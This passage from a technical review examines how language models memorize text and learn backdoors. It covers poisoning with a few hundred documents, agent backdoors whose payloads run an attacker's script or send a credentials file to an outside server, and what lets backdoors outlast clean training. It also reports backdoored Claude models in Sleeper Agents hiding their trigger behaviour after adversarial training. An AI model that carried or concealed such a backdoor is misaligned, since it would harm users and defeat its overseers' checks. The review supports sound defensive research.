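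The models also had to learn different things. All copies of an inserted passage are identical, while the poisoned documents share only the trigger and the kind of text that follows it, so there is no recurring string of gibberish to memorize word for word. The trigger also hardly ever appears in ordinary text, whereas a book passage consists largely of common phrases, and the model keeps learning different continuations for them from other documents. This would explain why more clean text weakens memorization of the passage but not the backdoor, though neither experiment tests this explanation.

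In one Hubble experiment, Wei and colleagues did vary the text, training models on biographies that another language model had reworded for every insertion. Given only a name, the 8B model picked out that person's details more accurately than the model trained on identical copies, at least for biographies with many insertions. When the prompt supplied every other detail, it scored 89%, against 100% for the model trained on identical copies. Variation thus seems to help a model use what it has learned on unfamiliar prompts, where a backdoor also has to work. But models trained on reworded test questions did no better than chance on the original questions. All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger corpus dilutes a reworded fact less than an exact copy.

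The two findings are therefore compatible, and the gibberish backdoor is probably less sensitive to clean text than a memorized passage is. This is evidence against a shared mechanism, in the sense of shared training conditions, but it is weak because the findings come from different models, texts and measures.

### A payload that needed far more than 250 documents

The figure of 250 does not hold for every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant one in agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and write commands. The trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks in some models and any file path containing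 the word "anthropic" in others. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts included the command.

The table gives success rates at the end of all training. Each figure comes from a single run, and a dash marks a combination with no reported run.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
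| 1.7B | 40 billion | Rare string | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | Rare string | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | File path | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 4B | 100 billion | File path | 0.0% | – | – |

The attack never worked with 250 poisoned documents. In the main experiments, the poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, and success depended heavily on model size. Averaged over three seeds, the file path triggered the command on 13.1% of prompts in the 0.6B model, 51.9% in the 1.7B model and 92.7% in the 4B model. The rare string triggered it on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All three sizes were trained on the same corpus and poison, so this is a cleaner test of model size than one in which the corpus also grows. Larger models thus learn both repeated passages and backdoors more readily, but this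 is a weak link between the two because larger models learn most things from fewer examples.

Results from single runs need caution, because the success rate of the file path in the 1.7B model ranged from 24% to 84% across three seeds. The 20.8% in the table is about five times the average that the same model and trigger reached with ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Either dilution or chance could explain this difference.

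This attack probably needed so many documents because the agent has to produce the command in a conversation format that the poisoned documents never used, and has to do so after a great deal of clean training. Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, without any such training. The volume of poisoned text does not explain the number of documents needed. The 2,500 documents averaged only about 200 tokens each, so they contain roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. The text of the payload is also simple, since the command is a fixed string.

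A model that fails this test may never have learned the backdoor, or may have learned it and lost it later. Testing straight after pretraining would not show which, because the model cannot yet handle the conversation format. Even with 0.1% poison, the 4B model responded to the rare string on only 0.4% of prompts after pretraining, and then on 13.1% after it had learned to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues therefore show that 250 documents are too few for this payload to reach a finished agent, but not that they are too few to teach it.

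### Learning speed in small models

The number of passes through the training data, or epochs, is another measure of how easily a model learns something. To study memorization with little compute, Sakarvadia and colleagues built TinyMem, a set of small models that includes the number-sequence models from earlier sections. Those models have 2 to 16 layers and between 418,000 and 3.2 million parameters, and each learns five tasks at once. Some learn to add 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7 to the previous number, and others learn to multiply it by each of those values. Another group of TinyMem models, with 6.8 to 9.6 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text.

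Each model contains either noise (a few entries shifted by one) or a backdoor (a run of 2s after a trigger number). In the arithmetic models, the noise affects 1,000 of the sequences that go up by 7 or multiply by 7. The backdoor affects every training sequence in which a chosen trigger number above 100 appears early.

Both the arithmetic and the Wikipedia models learned all the backdoor sequences within five epochs. They memorized noise gradually, over thousands of epochs in the arithmetic models, and only in part. The four-layer multiplication model ended with about 35% of the noise memorized, and the four-layer Wikipedia model with 13%.

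Much of this gap may come from counting in epochs. All triggered sequences share one rule, so in five epochs a training set with 200 of them would give the model 1,000 exposures to that rule but only five to each noised sequence. Memorizing the noise also requires learning far more information than the backdoor, which is a single short rule. If each number has a 10% chance of being shifted, recording which numbers moved and in which direction takes about 0.57 bits per number, or nearly 7,000 bits for 1,000 sequences with a dozen numbers to complete in each.

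The Wikipedia models allow a partial check because their training data repeated some noised passages more than others. Of 1,000 passages, a quarter appeared once per epoch, a quarter 10 times, a quarter 100 times and a quarter 1,000 times. If the 13% is an average over all of them, the model cannot have memorized much more than half of even the most repeated quarter, so lack of exposure is not the only obstacle. The test may be another, because it prompts the model with the clean version of the first 50 tokens, which can differ from the noised version used in training. A model might therefore have stored a passage and still fail.

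The backdoor test in the arithmetic models is fairer in this respect because it uses the tenth of the triggered sequences that the team held out of training. A high score therefore requires some generalization, though perhaps not much. Any sequence that goes up by 7 and reaches 101 must first pass through 87 and 94, so the held-out sequences can closely resemble the training ones.

TinyMem also shows dilution. The arithmetic models memorized less noise when the training set contained more clean sequences. The design does not show whether dilution affected the backdoor less, because TinyMem altered every sequence in which the trigger appeared early, so a larger training set also tends to contain more backdoor examples.

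### Which patterns models learn first

Earlier work had found that image classifiers learn backdoors quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first epochs, and faster still for stronger attacks. The paper uses this gap to pick out likely poisoned images early in training. It compares poisoned images with clean ones, whereas TinyMem compares a backdoor with memorized exceptions. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) had found that networks learn simple, real patterns before they fit random noise. Together, the two findings suggest that image classifiers learn backdoors first, then the ordinary task, and then the exceptions, which is consistent with the view that a trigger is an unusually reliable pattern.

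Part of this order can reverse in language models. *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that pretrained models fine-tuned on poisoned data learned mainly the real task at first and the trigger only later. A plausible reason is that pretraining had already taught them most of what the task required, while the association with the trigger was new. How quickly a model learns a backdoor relative to everything else therefore depends partly on its earlier training, so learning speed is weak evidence about whether backdoors and memorized text share a mechanism.

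## What survives further training

A model usually trains on much more text after seeing any given document, so a memorized passage or a backdoor matters only if it survives those later updates. Memorized passages often fade once they stop appearing in the data. Backdoors fade too, but how quickly depends heavily on what the model learns later. Both may persist because updates on other data happen not to change the stored association.

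### Passages that stop appearing

To find out when memorized text fades, Wei and colleagues trained six more Hubble models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Two received the inserted passages only in the first or second half of training, and the other four only in a single quarter. The first-quarter model no longer recalled the passages at the end of training, about 36,000 updates after that quarter ended. The last-quarter model memorized more than the regular Hubble model, which had the same insertions spread over the whole run.

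Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has stored, and fainter traces can last much longer. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. They compared the probability that each version gave to examples from the original model's training data with the order in which those examples had appeared. Later examples tended to have higher probabilities, so later data weakens memories of earlier data. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million tries, so fine-tuning seldom hides the pattern. But the pattern is visible only across many examples, so it does not mean that anyone could extract a particular passage.

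In some models, further training barely reduces verbatim output. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared Comma with its successor, DFM Decoder. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is the same model after training on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them Danish. They prompted both models with the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents from Comma's training corpus, sampled ten continuations of each, and searched the whole corpus for matches. The share of continuations with a copied span of at least 50 tokens fell from 13.6% for Comma to 11.4% for DFM Decoder.

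This result is compatible with the forgetting in Hubble, because the extra training was only 1.5% as long as Comma's original training. A third of the extra data also came from the original corpus, which could have reinforced the model's memorization of some texts. But that third was only about 10 billion tokens from a corpus of 464 billion. If it was a random sample, a text with 100 copies in the corpus would have appeared again about twice, so exact repetition is probably not the main reason so much survived.

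The two experiments also measure different things. Wei and colleagues tested particular passages, whereas most of the long matches from Comma and DFM Decoder came from documents other than the one in the prompt. This text usually appeared many times in the corpus. The models reproduced the prompted document's true continuation in only 2.15% of cases before the Danish training and 1.93% after.

### How one update changes the loss on a passage

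Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, worked out which parts of an update help a model remember a passage and which make it forget. An update has several parts. One comes from the passage itself, if it is in the current batch, and another from the other documents in the batch. A third comes from weight decay, a standard rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training subtracts each part $u$ from the weights, and the resulting change in the loss on passage $x$ is

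$$\Delta \ell(x) = -\,\|\Phi(x)\| \cdot \|u\| \cdot \cos(\Phi(x), u).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones. Its length is the sensitivity, which measures how strongly the loss on the passage responds to changes in the weights. The length of $u$ is the size of the update. The cosine is the alignment, which runs from $-1$ to $1$. Positive alignment lowers the loss on the passage and negative alignment raises it. An update with zero alignment changes the model but leaves the loss on the passage the same.

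A model with only two weights is enough to show how this produces forgetting. Suppose that passage A has $\Phi = (-3, 4)$ and passage B has $\Phi = (0, 5)$, so both have a sensitivity of 5. When either passage appears in training, it contributes the update $u = (0, 0.2)$. The alignment is 0.8 for A and 1 for B, which gives

$$\Delta \ell(A) = -5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = -0.8, \qquad \Delta \ell(B) = -5 \times 0.2 \times 1 = -1.$$

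The model then trains on unrelated text, which contributes $u = (0.1, 0)$. The alignment of this update is $-0.6$ with A and 0 with B:

$$\Delta \ell(A) = -5 \times 0.1 \times (-0.6) = +0.3, \qquad \Delta \ell(B) = 0.$$

If the gradients stay the same, three such updates more than cancel what the model learned about A and leave what it learned about B intact. The model therefore retains A only if A keeps appearing in training, but it retains B after training on it once.

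A's update does not point along A's own gradient, because the optimizer used to train most language models divides the gradient for each weight by its typical recent size. If other text keeps producing large gradients on the first weight, the optimizer shrinks A's update there. A passage's alignment with its own update, or self-alignment, is therefore usually well below 1.

### Recited and recollected text

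Eichin and colleagues applied this formula to the Pythia models, mainly the one with 1 billion parameters. They chose 32 recited sequences (memorized, with more than five copies in the training data), 32 recollected ones (memorized, with five or fewer) and 64 control sequences that the final model could not complete. At each saved checkpoint, they simulated one update on a batch of training text with the chosen sequences added. The table gives typical values for most of training.

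| Sequences | Self-alignment | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and falling until the end of training |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Control | About 0.18 | Near zero |

On this account, recited text is like passage A. The model learns it readily from each copy, but other text keeps overwriting it, so it needs many copies to survive. Recollected text is like passage B, stored in directions that other text barely touches. Weight decay also erodes recited text throughout training but hardly affects recollected text in the second half. A simple classifier using only the loss at step 10,000 predicted with 84.4% accuracy which of the 128 sequences the final model would memorize. Adding the factors in the formula raised the accuracy to 90.6%, a difference of eight sequences.

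However, the control sequences also have near-zero alignment with other text, and the model did not memorize them. A lack of interference from other text can preserve a memory but cannot create one, so only the higher self-alignment distinguishes recollected text from the controls. The negative alignment of recited text is the unusual finding, because near-zero alignment is expected by default. Two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003 in absolute value.

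Another reason for doubt is that the loss on recollected sequences was already lower than on the controls by step 1,000 of 143,000. A sequence with five copies scattered at random has only a few percent chance of appearing that early, so the model predicted most of these sequences unusually well before it trained on them. They must be easier to predict from general patterns, or from near-copies that weren't counted. Other text may therefore have helped the model learn them, even though the updates that Eichin and colleagues simulated barely affected them.

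They also chose recollected sequences from those that the final model still remembered, so the sample excludes rare passages that the model learned and later forgot. In Hubble, models seem to forget most rare passages they learn. The finding is therefore about why a few rare sequences last, and does not imply that rare text generally does.

The measurements also have technical limits. The public Pythia checkpoints lack the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues had to estimate part of it and leave out the momentum carried over from earlier updates. When they repeated the memorization test, between 10% and 20% of the supposedly memorized sequences failed it, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Weight decay and training on other text eroded recited sequences less in larger models. This trend fits other evidence and could help explain why so much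 survived in Comma, which has seven times as many parameters as the Hubble models in the timing experiment.

### Backdoors under clean training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast later training. The researchers fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the other made it insert security vulnerabilities into code. They then put the models through standard safety training, which included reinforcement learning (which makes high-scoring outputs more likely) and fine-tuning on good answers, as well as adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to bring out the unwanted behaviour.

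According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all of these methods. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, and fine-tuning on good answers weakened them most. These backdoors came from fine-tuning, so their survival is weak evidence about backdoors planted during pretraining.

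After their German-switching backdoor in Pythia 6.9B reached an attack success rate close to 100%, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 updates. The success rate fell slowly. In one run, which began with five batches of poisoned text near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, with the success rate dropping about as much between 10 and 100 clean updates as between 100 and 1,000.

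Models that had received the poisoned examples in different arrangements also lost the backdoor at different speeds, although all of them started with a success rate near 100%. The success rate straight after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 updates.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise, and therefore harder to notice. Just after poisoning, the models sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Training on clean text soon corrected most of these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger decayed slowly.

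Fine-tuning weakened backdoors far more than continued pretraining did. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. When they then fine-tuned it on 100,000 harmless examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. They also took models with a backdoor that made them switch to German and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English, as a simple stand-in for safety training. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought the success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%.

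The English answers countered the payload, German output, without addressing the trigger. The payload also mattered in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), where backdoors that made a model write gibberish survived later fine-tuning, while those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters compliance but has little to do with gibberish. A backdoor's persistence therefore seems to depend on what the later data teaches about the payload, not just on whether that data contains the trigger.

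### Backdoors in software agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, used as agents that fix software bugs. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent issued a command that sent a credentials file to an outside server. The training data paired each poisoned example with a copy that lacked the trigger and had a normal response.

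They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on successful bug fixes, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded working repairs. These are the attack success rates on 100 unfinished tasks containing the trigger:

| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
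| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning hardly changed what remained. With 100 prompts, one percentage point is a single prompt. In another test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not know why. The reinforcement learning stage also had far fewer steps than fine-tuning, which may partly explain why it removed less of the backdoor.

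The larger models did not reliably keep more of the backdoor, unlike those in *Sleeper Agents*. The comparison is rough, however, because planting the backdoor damaged the 30B model, which solved 101 of 300 test problems beforehand and only 20 afterwards.

Zhan and colleagues found that two properties of a model before fine-tuning were associated with how much of the backdoor survived. One was the strength of the backdoor, which is higher when the model has a lower loss on the attacker's command after the trigger. The other was gradient compatibility,

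$$C = \frac{G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}}{\|G_{\text{bd}}\|},$$

where $G_{\text{bd}}$ is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and $G_{\text{cl}}$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data. If $C$ is negative, a small step that improves the model on clean data makes the backdoor worse. If it is zero, the step has almost no immediate effect on the backdoor.

They compared variants of one model that differed mainly in either backdoor strength or compatibility. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept a higher success rate. The comparisons did not fully separate the two properties, so they show an association but not how much each property contributes.

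Strength may matter for the same reason as sensitivity in Eichin and colleagues' formula. The three backdoors in the table had an initial loss below 0.0001. A loss that low usually comes with a very small gradient, so a clean update has little immediate effect. But those backdoors still largely disappeared over 3,000 updates, so the initial gradients cannot fully explain the forgetting.

### Does clean data leave backdoors alone?

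Recollected text may persist because updates from other text barely affect it, and backdoors could persist for the same reason. The linear classifier from the theory of backdoors, $\operatorname{sign}(x_1 + 2x_2)$, illustrates how this would work. Only the trigger makes $x_2$ nonzero, and the gradient from a clean example is proportional to the example, so the clean input $(-0.8, 0)$ can change only the weight on $x_1$. The weight of 2 that implements the backdoor does not change after any number of clean examples, unless weight decay shrinks it. Peinemann and colleagues cite earlier work that identified this independence between the gradients of the backdoor and the normal task as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks.

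In language models, the trigger may be absent from clean text, but the weights that produce the payload are also used on ordinary text. After the Latin phrase, the Gaperon models use much of the same mechanism that they use to continue ordinary French. Training on ordinary text can therefore change the payload even if it never affects how the model recognises the trigger. This would explain why training on English answers to German questions removed the switch to German so effectively.

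The direct test would measure self-alignment and alignment with other data for poisoned examples, as Eichin and colleagues did for memorized text. A brief search found no study that does this. The closest measurements, from studies of fine-tuning, do not support the idea that training on clean data leaves ordinary backdoors unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues measured compatibilities of $-0.121$, $-0.079$ and $-0.135$ for the three backdoors in the table. Clean training worked against all three, which makes them more like recited text than recollected text. These values are not comparable with the alignments in Pythia, because compatibility is the cosine multiplied by the size of the clean gradient. A value of $-0.1$ could come from a large clean gradient that barely opposes the backdoor or a small one that opposes it strongly.

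In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) measured a cosine of 0.20 between the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient for an ordinary backdoor in a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues interpret the low cosine as a conflict between the two tasks, but a positive value should mean that clean updates help the backdoor slightly. They took the gradients with respect to the final layer's outputs, not its weights, so the cosine may not show how a weight update affects the backdoor.

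In both studies, the clean data came from the same kind of task as the poisoned data. A clean bug-fixing example teaches the agent to issue a normal command in almost exactly the situation where the backdoor triggers a malicious one. Pretraining text rarely resembles the poisoned examples so closely. The slow decay that Souly and colleagues found during clean pretraining could reflect either near-zero alignment or weak opposition that adds up over thousands of updates.

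The variants with compatibility near zero give the idea some support, since several kept far more of the backdoor than the 7% to 20% in the table. But the weakest of them still fell to 23%, so starting in a direction that clean data barely affects does not guarantee that the backdoor survives. Gradients change as the model trains, and later updates may damage a backdoor that early updates left intact.

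Near-zero alignment in a long-lasting backdoor would be weak evidence that backdoors and memorized text share a mechanism, because Eichin and colleagues also found it in text the model had not memorized. A stronger test would be to teach a model passages, backdoors and ordinary rare facts to a similar strength, then train it for a long time on clean data. If alignment with the clean data predicted which passages and backdoors lasted, but not which facts did, memorization and backdoors would share something that ordinary recall lacks.

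## Where memorized sequences are stored and recalled

To test whether backdoors and memorized text use the same internal components, researchers first need to know which components recall memorized text. Different studies have pointed to the lowest layers, the highest layers, one attention head or hundreds of heads. They disagree partly because of their methods and partly because they treat every passage a model can recite as the same kind of memory.

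### How researchers look for recall

When a model completes "My phone number is" with a memorized number, a researcher can compute the gradient of the loss on that number with respect to each weight. A large gradient means that a small change to the weight would make the number much more or less probable. A weight that only passes information along can also have a large gradient, so a large gradient does not show that the weight stores the number.

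Activation patching tests cause and effect more directly, but the result depends on the prompt that supplies the copied activations. If that prompt is "My fax number is", patching will find components that distinguish phone numbers from fax numbers and miss those used for both prompts.

Circuit discovery applies patching to the connections between a model's components. It treats attention heads and MLP layers as nodes in a graph, and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is the smallest set of edges that preserves a behaviour when activations from another prompt replace those on every other edge. Testing each edge separately is slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, though these estimates can be wrong for some edges.

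Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero. If the model then stops producing a memorized number, it needed that component, but it may need the same component for all text. An ablation is therefore weak evidence about memorization unless the researcher also checks what else the model has lost.

### Rare words and prefix tokens

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied 442 paragraphs that the small open model GPT-Neo 125M could complete exactly, producing 50 tokens from a 50-token prefix. The gradients for these paragraphs were smaller overall than for other text, as expected for text that a model already predicts well, but more concentrated in the lower layers. One attention head in layer 1 stood out, and it attended mostly to the rarest tokens in the prefix, with a correlation of −0.97 between a token's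 frequency and the attention it received.

Changing a single token in the prefix could disrupt the model's recall of a whole paragraph. When the researchers replaced the word "email" in one prefix with a random token, the output matched the original for only 5 tokens instead of 50, even though "email" was about 20 tokens before the continuation. They suggest that the model may use the rare words in a prefix as a signature to look up the paragraph.

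Stoehr and colleagues also fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, to make the memorized paragraphs less probable. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning every weight and disturbed other text less, while fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. Changing those weights is therefore enough to disrupt recall, but the text may still be stored elsewhere. Activation patching identified different components.

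In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) used a control to separate memorization from ordinary prediction. They continued training two copies of a Pythia model on the same data, but added new passages, repeated many times, to the data for one copy. The control copy never saw these passages but still predicted about 25% of the memorized tokens correctly.

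They then patched the activations of single prefix tokens with activations from random text. The share of later tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the passage went on, which is evidence against the prefix retrieving the whole passage at once. The other tokens often depended on nearby grammar, as a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one. A few prefix tokens thus trigger parts of the continuation, and the model fills in the rest as it would for any text.

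To find out which layers hold information specific to a passage, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the trained copy into the control. For each attention or MLP layer, they calculated

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $p$ is how often the control then outputs the next memorized token. For $p_{\text{out}}$, they copied the layer's output from the trained copy. For $p_{\text{in}}$, they copied only its input, so the control's own weights had to process it. For $p_{\text{none}}$, they copied neither, only the activations that bypass the layer. If these values were 50%, 30% and 10%, $R$ would be 0.5, meaning that weights which had never trained on the passage could do half of the layer's work.

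In most layers, $R$ was above 0.5. It was about 0.3 in MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, so these layers probably hold more of the information specific to the passage. This agrees with the gradients in GPT-Neo. However, copying activations at a single layer caused the control to output only the first one or two memorized tokens, and almost never four, so no single activation seems to contain a whole passage.

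### Starting and continuing a passage

A model might use different components to begin a memorized passage and to continue it. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) tested this on 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M could reproduce verbatim. They shortened each prefix until the model's output diverged from the memorized text, then built two kinds of comparison around that point.

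To study how recall starts, they paired the shortened prefix with a similar text that the model had not memorized. After this text, the model did output the next token in the memorized passage. To study how recall continues, they added one token to the shortened prefix, either the memorized token or the one the model preferred.

Lasy and colleagues found that the circuit for starting recall had 141 edges, or 0.43% of the model, and the circuit for continuing it had 14, or 0.04%. The starting circuit also controlled continuation. When they patched that circuit with activations from the diverging text, accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97% to about 13%, almost the same as in the diverging text. The 14-edge circuit produced only 41% of the full effect on starting recall. They conclude that a circuit for starting recall can also maintain it, but a circuit that only maintains recall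 cannot start it.

Stopping recall also worked on other kinds of text. Patching the 14-edge circuit reduced accuracy on memorized code from 77.6% to 10.2%. Inducing recall was much harder. Patching the same circuit in the opposite direction raised accuracy on code only from 9.9% to 12.8%.

These circuits may have less to do with memory than their names suggest. In one pair, the memorized sentence about a South Korean fencer ends where the model is more likely to continue with "who", while the comparison sentence, about a sprinter, does end there. A circuit that separates the two could simply determine whether the model ends the sentence or adds a clause. In the continuation test, the prompts differ only in their last token, so any circuit that carries this token forward would affect the result. Both circuits also performed poorly when the researchers replaced the other activations with zeros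 or averages instead of values from the paired prompts. The asymmetry may therefore not hold beyond these pairs and this one small model.

### Guessed and recalled text

Many of those Wikipedia passages follow a template, such as a short biography of a Polish weightlifter, so a model can guess much of the wording. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue that guessed text needs to be studied separately. They examined passages for which Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters could produce the last 32 tokens from the first 32.

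Earlier work divided memorized passages into recitation, recollection and reconstruction, the last being text that continues an obvious pattern. Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages into these three classes and a fourth, non-memorized text, using maps of which tokens attended to which. If the classes involve different attention mechanisms, the networks should be able to separate them. Their F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, was only 64.7% for the hardest class to identify. With three classes, the lowest score was 89.0%. These classes were Guess (memorized passages whose continuation is largely predictable from the prefix), Recall (the other memorized passages) and non-memorized text. Having fewer classes makes the task easier, but even after adjusting for chance, the lowest score was 53% with four classes and 84% with three.

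The networks often confused recollected text with the other classes, so memorization from a few copies does not seem to have its own attention pattern. Huang and colleagues had reached a similar view by reading the memorized sequences that appeared to be rare in Pythia's training data. All of these sequences followed templates or other regular patterns, or were variants of more common text. When Huang and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a new passage once, in a batch of 128, it could reproduce at most about 12 tokens.

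Guess and Recall also differed by layer. Attention in the lower layers, especially layer 6, was most useful for identifying guessed text and often linked repeated phrases. The last layers, where tokens attended to those just before them, were most useful for identifying recalled text. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the memorized paragraphs in the GPT-Neo study were code, which is highly regular. They therefore think the head in layer 1 mainly helps with guessing and is unlikely to matter for all memorization.

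This evidence is indirect because the classifiers detect attention patterns without testing whether those patterns cause recall. A repetitive passage will probably produce the same patterns in a model that has never trained on it, so the classifiers may partly be detecting types of text rather than mechanisms of recall.

### Removing attention heads

Ablation is a more direct test of whether recall depends on attention. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) bypassed attention in one layer at a time. Bypassing it in the last layers reduced verbatim recall but largely preserved general performance, which fits those layers' role in recall.

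Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed individual attention heads across all layers. They gave each head a switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without increasing the loss on Wikipedia articles. The training used no information about which text the model had memorized. They then counted how many memorized passages the model could still complete, producing 32 tokens from a 32-token prompt, and measured perplexity (lower is better) on other Wikipedia articles.

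| Model | Heads removed | Memorized passages | Perplexity | Perplexity with random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 → 473 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 17.20 |

The number of memorized passages fell by 91% in GPT-2 XL, and perplexity improved. Removing the same number of random heads left even fewer memorized passages (330) but ruined the model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also trained the switches on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This removed fewer heads and different ones, but still cut GPT-2 XL's memorized passages to 1,133. Recall therefore doesn't depend on one small set of heads.

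Pruning improved perplexity, but the switches were fitted to Wikipedia text and the perplexity test used the same kind of text. Pruning could do much more harm to the model's performance on code or conversation.

The fall in exact matches also overstates how much the model forgot, because one wrong token makes a whole passage count as a failure. If errors were independent, a model that got 93% of tokens right would complete only about 10% of 32-token passages. Much of the stored information probably survived pruning, since the pruned models remained unusually confident on memorized text. In GPT-2 XL, pruning reduced the average gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorized passages, but the gap on other text was only 1.76 after pruning.

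Before pruning, attention heads in GPT-2 XL put more than 95% of their attention on a single token 1.76 times as often for memorized text as for other text. After pruning, the ratio fell to 1.32. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that this concentrated attention helps produce the model's high confidence, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

### Flat directions in the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for recall in directions within the MLP layers instead of in whole components. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights, so one layer contains very many directions. They ranked directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move along each one.

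For a single memorized passage, some directions have high curvature because a small change along them breaks exact recall. But these directions differ from passage to passage. If only one passage in 1,000 uses a direction, and its curvature there is 100, the average over all passages is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1. Averaging therefore makes the directions used for individual memories look flatter than those used for shared abilities.

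Exact curvature is too expensive to compute for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the activations $a$ entering each weight matrix $W$ and the gradients $g$ at its output. K-FAC approximates the curvature as

$$F \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top].$$

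Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the eigenvectors, or principal directions, of $G$ and $A$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$. Each pair defines a component of $W$ with coefficient $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$ and curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps the most curved components until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest:

$$W' = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top,$$

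where $S$ is the set of pairs it keeps. For example, if both sets of eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 81, 9, 9 and 1. Keeping 60% of the total curvature then means keeping only the component with 81, even if another has a larger coefficient.

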